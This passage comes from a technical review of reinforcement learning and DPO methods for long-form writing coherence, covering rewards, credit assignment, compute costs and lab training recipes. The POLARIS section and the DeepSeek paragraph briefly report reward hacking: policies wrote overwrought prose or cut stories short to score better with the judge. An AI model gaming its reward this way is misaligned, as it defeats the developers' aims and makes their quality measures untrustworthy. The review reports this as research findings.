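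Little of the improvement appeared on LongBench-Write, where the quality score rose by half a point with PPO and fell by 0.7 points with GRPO. Coherence is only one of the six ratings behind that score. The SFT model already scored above 92, which left little room for improvement.

The form of the reward again made a large difference. On WritingBench, PPO raised the score from 83.7 to 84.5 when the judge rated each answer separately, and to 87.0 when it compared the answer with a reference. But when the reference was the best available answer from the start of training, the score fell to 82.5, below the SFT model's, because the policy's answers seldom won and so received few positive rewards.

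The Qwen model also became better at answering questions about long documents. Its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 27.6% after the first round of SFT, then rose to 31.8% after PPO. Lei and colleagues suggest that writing a coherent long text requires a model to understand what it has already written. If so, that understanding could also help it avoid contradictions, but they did not count contradictions in its output.

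### Rewards for stories

The POLARIS experiments provide more direct evidence about coherence. Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,388 prompts, each matched to a published human story of up to 4,000 words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored the model's stories on 16 qualities. Six raised the score, including narrative arc and depth of character, and ten lowered it, including incoherence, structural drift and predictability. A separate formula penalised repeated phrases.

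The researchers had to revise this reward as the policy learned to exploit it. Models rewarded for the positive qualities wrote overwrought prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. Stories shorter than requested scored too well because the judge found fewer faults in them. The final reward for these stories is therefore multiplied by the square root of the fraction of the requested length they reach, so a story that stops a quarter of the way through receives half the reward.

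As training proceeds, the stories in a GRPO group can also receive increasingly similar scores, which can stall learning. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore added the human story to each group of five machine-written ones. Its advantage was

Â_human = α × (r_human − mean of the five) / (standard deviation of the five)

with α rising to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the five stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the human story scores 0.60, its advantage is 1.6. The update makes the human text more probable, as SFT would, but only to the extent that it scores better than the model's own attempts.

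GPT-5.4, which played no part in training, scored the results.

| Training | All lengths | 8,000 to 12,000 words requested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| SFT on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |

SFT made the stories far worse and much too long. This was probably due more to fine-tuning on fewer than 1,400 human stories than to SFT in general, since SFT had greatly improved the models in *Writing-RL*. GRPO's gains are more informative because they held for stories three times as long as any in training.

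The researchers also measured coherence separately. When requests grew from 1,000–4,000 words to 8,000–12,000, the penalty for incoherence rose by 72% for the starting model and by 31% for the model trained with GRPO and human stories. On a second, 20-point scoring guide, coherence fell by 4.0 points for the starting model and 1.8 for the trained one. Part of the trained model's advantage may come from writing less. At the longest setting, it wrote 72% of the words requested and the starting model wrote 88%, so the trained model had fewer chances to contradict itself.

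Two human readers preferred the trained model to the starting model in 67.5% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. They praised its voice and its attention to the prompt, but they repeatedly noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions. Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty for incoherence reduced the problem but did not solve it.

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a reward that does not depend on a judge's taste. It trains a model to plan the next chapter of an existing book, and rewards each plan by how much it helps a frozen copy of the original model predict the real chapter. A plan cannot earn this reward through impressive vocabulary alone, but a good plan for a different continuation may earn nothing. Training covers only the plan, so the chapter itself can still be incoherent. Gurung and Lapata chose GRPO partly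 because it does not need a value network, and note that their reward would also work with an offline dataset.

Other researchers use generative reward models, which are language models that write their judgements as text. Rajendhran and colleagues mention *Writing-Zero*, by Jia and colleagues, as an early example for open-ended writing. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), such a model compares each story with one picked at random from the same group. Eight stories need seven comparisons this way, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. However, all the rewards in the group then depend on the random pick.

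*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger generative reward models produced better writing policies, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. A reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs did not reliably predict how well it trained a policy, and some partly trained reward models worked better than fully trained ones. Developers who want to reward coherence therefore cannot choose a reward model by test accuracy alone, and also have to train a policy with it and read what the policy writes.

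### A reward for every paragraph

All the methods described so far give one reward, or one set of rewards, to a whole text. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests giving each paragraph of a report its own reward. The model writes eight versions of the next paragraph from the same opening. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 on three points: whether it fits the outline, follows coherently from the text so far, and addresses the question. GRPO then compares the eight versions with one another.

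If a whole report's reward is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards, an ordinary update changes the probability of paragraph t in the direction

(rₜ + R_others) × ∇ log π(paragraph t | text so far)

When a report receives a single reward, the reward used to train each paragraph includes R_others, the reward for all the other paragraphs. Training therefore makes a weak paragraph in a strong report more probable and a strong paragraph in a weak report less probable. Scoring each paragraph separately removes R_others. LongDPO solves the same problem for DPO by using pairs of passages.

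The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. One version scored each paragraph but added up the scores before training. Another picked the best of eight complete reports, without any training.

| Method | Overall | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| Best of eight reports | 34.8 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, one score per report | 33.4 | 34.5 |
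| GRPO, paragraph scores added up | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO, separate paragraph scores | 35.6 | 39.1 |

Training with one score per report helped less than generating eight reports and keeping the best. Scoring each paragraph and adding the scores together raised the result by 0.7 points, and applying the scores separately raised it by another 1.5. Both versions used the same kind of scores, so the second gain isolates the effect of credit assignment. Human annotators ranked three versions of each report from best to worst, giving the paragraph method an average rank of 1.84, compared with 2.41 for whole-report training and 2.72 for the untrained model.

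Separate scores also made training more stable. Without a KL penalty, training on one score per report collapsed after about 80 steps. With the penalty, it did not collapse but levelled off at a quality score of about 3.3, while training on separate paragraph scores reached 4.3. LongWriter-Zero, however, trained for 150 steps on whole-text rewards without a KL penalty and did not collapse. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), a very weak penalty (β = 0.0005) worked slightly better than none.

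Xu and colleagues then removed the coherence score from the reward for a 32-billion-parameter model. Readability fell from 41.8 to 39.3, which they describe as the main effect. But it fell slightly further, to 39.1, when they removed the score for fitting the outline instead, and to 37.8 when they removed the one for relevance. The experiment shows that three scores work better than two, but not that the coherence score has a special effect on readability.

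Another limitation of paragraph rewards is that the judge checks whether a paragraph fits what came before, but not how it affects the paragraphs that follow. An opening that introduces too many topics may score well even if it makes a coherent report harder to write. Splitting reports too finely also lowered the overall score, from 37.0 with six segments to 33.6 with ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that very small segments damage the coherence of the whole.

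### DPO beside online training

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same model with DPO and with online reinforcement learning on the same task of writing several thousand words. Wu and colleagues report no DPO run on LongWriter-Zero's data, and Lei and colleagues report none on their own data. Xu and colleagues left out PPO and DPO so that only the reward would vary.

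Some benchmark tables include both models trained with DPO and models trained with reinforcement learning. On LongBench-Write, Wu and colleagues give the DPO version of LongWriter 82.6 for length and 85.4 for quality, and LongWriter-Zero 84.2 and 88.4. In tests by Lei and colleagues, the two models averaged 68.0 and 76.7 respectively over three benchmarks. LongWriter-Zero's higher scores could be due to its size (32 billion parameters, against 9 billion for the DPO model), its different base model or its 30 billion tokens of extra pretraining.

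The nearest controlled comparison covers ordinary requests and creative writing, not texts of several thousand words. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with PPO, GRPO and online DPO, using the same reward model and about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. All three algorithms learned from responses sampled during training, and GRPO gave the best overall results.

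Each run had a counterpart in which the model reasoned before answering. Reasoning improved average performance under all three algorithms, but its benefit was less consistent in creative writing. Among the four GRPO pairs that began with SFT, it raised the creative writing score by between 0.7 and 4.8 points in three and lowered it by 3.3 in the fourth. The 553 Elo points that planning added to LongWriter-Zero look like a much larger gain, though the scales are not comparable. Planning may matter more for a long report than for a short piece, but LongWriter-Zero also started from a base model and had to learn how to answer at all.

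## What model developers use, and what each method costs

PPO-based RLHF keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. DPO needs only the first two. GRPO has no value network, and it needs no reward model when a program can check the answers. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute used no reward model in the final training stage of its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model because a program could check the answers.

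### Memory

A frozen network with 7 billion parameters takes roughly 14 GB of memory, or about 2 bytes per parameter. Training a network of that size takes roughly 112 GB, or about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights.

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
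| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |

An H100, a common Nvidia training chip (GPU), has 80 GB of memory, so PPO needs at least four here and DPO at least two. Storing the intermediate results of each pass takes additional memory, which grows with the length of the text.

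The setup in the last row is possible because DPO's completions never change, so developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Lambert (2026) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this halves peak memory, but under the assumptions above, the reference model's weights account for only 11%.

Online training also needs copies of the policy to generate the samples. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model in *Olmo 3*, 20 eight-GPU machines each ran their own copy to generate text, while eight more machines did the training.

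### The cost of writing long samples

Generating a 5,000-token answer takes 5,000 passes through the network, one after another, or 100 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Extra machines can generate more answers at once, but they cannot finish a single answer sooner. Training on a finished text is much faster because the network processes all its tokens in parallel.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this difference in GPU-hours for Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model used 68,500 GPU-hours to write text and 27,400 to train on it, and the training GPUs were idle for about 75% of that training time. Training covered about 18.7 billion tokens, so each million tokens took 3.7 GPU-hours of writing and 0.37 of active training, a ratio of ten to one.

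These rates can be used to estimate the cost of training on 1,000 prompts with 5,000-token answers. Suppose every network has 32 billion parameters, each method goes through the data once, and scoring a text costs a third as much as training on it. PPO samples one answer per prompt, online DPO two and GRPO eight. GRPO runs without a KL penalty, and the estimate ignores prompt tokens and idle time.

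| Method | New tokens | GPU-hours for writing | GPU-hours for scoring and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | None | 0 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 5 million | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| Online DPO | 10 million | 36.6 | 6.1 |
| GRPO | 40 million | 146.5 | 19.5 |

Generating samples takes up 79% of the total for PPO and 88% for GRPO. PPO appears to use less compute than GRPO only because it samples fewer answers per prompt. The rates are also uncertain. Generation in the 32B Instruct model's run took 5.1 GPU-hours per million tokens, which would raise GRPO's figure to 202. Both rates count only the tokens used in training, so they include the GPU time spent on samples that the software discarded.

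DPO loses part of its advantage if developers first have to create the preference pairs. Sampling two answers per prompt from the starting model takes 36.6 GPU-hours, the same as in online DPO. However, developers can reuse the pairs, so five DPO runs with different settings would take about 62 GPU-hours in total, compared with 214 for five online runs. Semi-online DPO still has to generate new samples, but the machines that generate them and those that train the model coordinate less often than in online DPO.

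Uneven sample lengths slow online training. The Olmo team's samples averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. Waiting for the longest sample in each group would have wasted up to 54% of the computing capacity for writing samples, so the team started a new sample as soon as another finished. Even so, a typical training step took 1,000 seconds, of which training itself took 125.

At a smaller scale, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that training only a small set of added parameters on a single H100 took about 11 hours with SFT and 33 with DPO. The threefold difference is plausible because DPO processes two completions per prompt and also runs a reference model. The paper's GRPO runs used four H100s.

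### Settings and data

DPO has fewer settings than PPO or GRPO, but it can be sensitive to them. In an earlier edition of the same book, Lambert recalls that DPO became popular only after developers had found suitable data and learned to use surprisingly low learning rates, which control the size of each update. The OLMo 2 team tried five rates between 0.0000008 and 0.0000025 for its 32B model, and the second highest worked best.

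More preference data does not always help. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on competition mathematics kept improving beyond that. The best amount for long writing could be different, and finding it would require tests on long texts.

GRPO adds settings for sampling and for the size of updates. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained the 7B Olmo 3 model, used groups of eight answers, a sampling temperature of 1.0, and separate upper and lower clipping limits. The Olmo team had also changed the algorithm to average the loss over all tokens in a batch and to stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. These changes address the original GRPO's two weaknesses with long stories.

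Finding good settings takes far more compute than the final run. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted about 65,000 GPU-hours of DPO experiments and 1.3 million of reinforcement learning experiments, each over 90% of its stage's total. The team did not have the compute to test every combination of data for reinforcement learning, and reused the 7B model's mixture for the 32B model.

DPO's data can be cheap. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO service to train GPT-4.1 mini on sets of only 438 pairs, although the aim was to shift the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Olmo 3 Think was trained on 200,000 pairs, but no one had to label them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers, on the assumption that the larger model's answers are usually better.

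This worked even though the chosen answers were no longer good enough to imitate. SFT on them lowered a 7B model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The benefit came from the contrast with worse text, as it seemed to in Ivison and colleagues' tests. The same approach could supply pairs for long stories without annotators having to read thousands of words. But the outputs of large and small models also differ in style and length, so DPO might teach those differences instead of coherence.

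### From PPO to DPO, 2022 to 2024

After InstructGPT, the standard recipe was SFT, a reward model and PPO. Some developers also used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers, a reward model picks the best, and SFT trains the model on those. Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023. Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods.

DPO then spread quickly among models with published weights. Zephyr popularised it in October 2023, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed. Developers used it mainly to improve conversation. Many people attributed Llama 3's high rank on Chatbot Arena to its personality, and Lambert describes its answers as more succinct and clever than its rivals'. Alibaba's developers reported that DPO made an early Qwen model more popular with human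 judges but lowered its benchmark scores.

Tülu 3, from late 2024, added a third stage after SFT and DPO. DPO made the model more conversational and improved skills such as mathematics and coding. The third stage, a short run of reinforcement learning, trained the model on problems with checkable answers. Lambert does not describe long writing as a main aim of these stages.

### Mixed recipes, 2025 and 2026

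With R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek shifted most of its training effort to reinforcement learning. R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, used GRPO with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because the policy might exploit it during large-scale training. DeepSeek also gave up on scoring each step of the reasoning, partly because steps were hard to define and to check for correctness. Paragraphs are natural steps in long writing, but judging them still requires a model that the policy could exploit.

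DeepSeek trained R1 itself in several more stages, including fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and then a final stage that combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. The larger Qwen3 models were trained similarly. In these models, preference training mainly refined a system built for reasoning.

Olmo 3, from late 2025, kept DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. For the Think model, DPO was meant to improve reasoning beyond what imitation could achieve. In a test on the 7B version, the average benchmark score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. The two methods therefore complemented each other, although the scores come from single runs and mostly measure mathematics, code and reasoning.

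The Instruct model was meant for everyday conversation, and the team used DPO to make its answers shorter. The team removed conversational pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, but the team preferred the shorter answers. The team then used reinforcement learning on a mix of checkable tasks and general conversation, with a language model judging the conversational answers. The table shows how the later 32B version, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, scored after each stage.

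| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

DPO produced the whole gain on AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning then reversed over a third of that gain but greatly improved performance in mathematics. These results don't allow a direct comparison of the algorithms, because the stages ran one after the other and used different data. Still, a laboratory can have good reasons to add reinforcement learning, even if a judge then finds ordinary answers less appealing.

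Several open-weight models have since adopted a different final stage, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers, and the specialists show it which next tokens they would have favoured. At each position the student typically reduces

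KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_teacher(· | sₜ))

where sₜ is again the prompt and the text so far, and the dot stands for every possible next token. Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with the first technical report on the modern form of this method. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combined nine specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combined more than ten. Zhipu's GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning first.

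This method resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. It addresses exposure bias, and it avoids much of the credit assignment problem because every token has a target. That makes it promising for long writing. However, a student can learn to keep a story consistent only if its teacher can, and generating the samples still takes a lot of compute.

DeepSeek V4 shows where preferences fit into such a recipe. DeepSeek trained specialist models with SFT and GRPO before merging them. For tasks that are hard to check, it used a generative reward model, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026). The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes Chinese writing among its tests of real-world tasks, but this does not establish that DeepSeek trained the model for coherence over thousands of words.

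### What the closed laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI described its early use of PPO in detail, and Anthropic published its early work on RLHF. Neither has released a full recipe for its current models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but outsiders do not know how much of that training uses PPO, DPO or a newer method.

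The fact that OpenAI offers DPO to customers is weak evidence of how it trains its own models. Customers often have small datasets and can't run online training, so DPO would suit them even if OpenAI used something else internally. The quality of ChatGPT's or Claude's long texts is therefore poor evidence for either method. That quality also depends on the model's size, its pretraining data and any planning it does before answering.

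### How much adoption proves

If DPO were much worse than PPO for most purposes, fewer developers would have kept it, because many test several methods internally and have a strong incentive to choose the best one. But DPO could remain popular even if it produced slightly worse models, because developers can test new data quickly with it, and data often matters more than the algorithm. Lambert thinks online reinforcement learning has a small advantage, yet recommends DPO on synthetic preference data as the starting point for most practitioners because it is simple and performs well.

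The growth of reinforcement learning since 2025 is also unclear evidence about writing. Developers adopted it largely for mathematics, code and agents, where programs can check the results. Once a developer has built the infrastructure, using it for preferences costs less, and Lambert expects more developers to do so. Reinforcement learning could therefore become standard for writing even if no developer has shown that it makes long texts more coherent.
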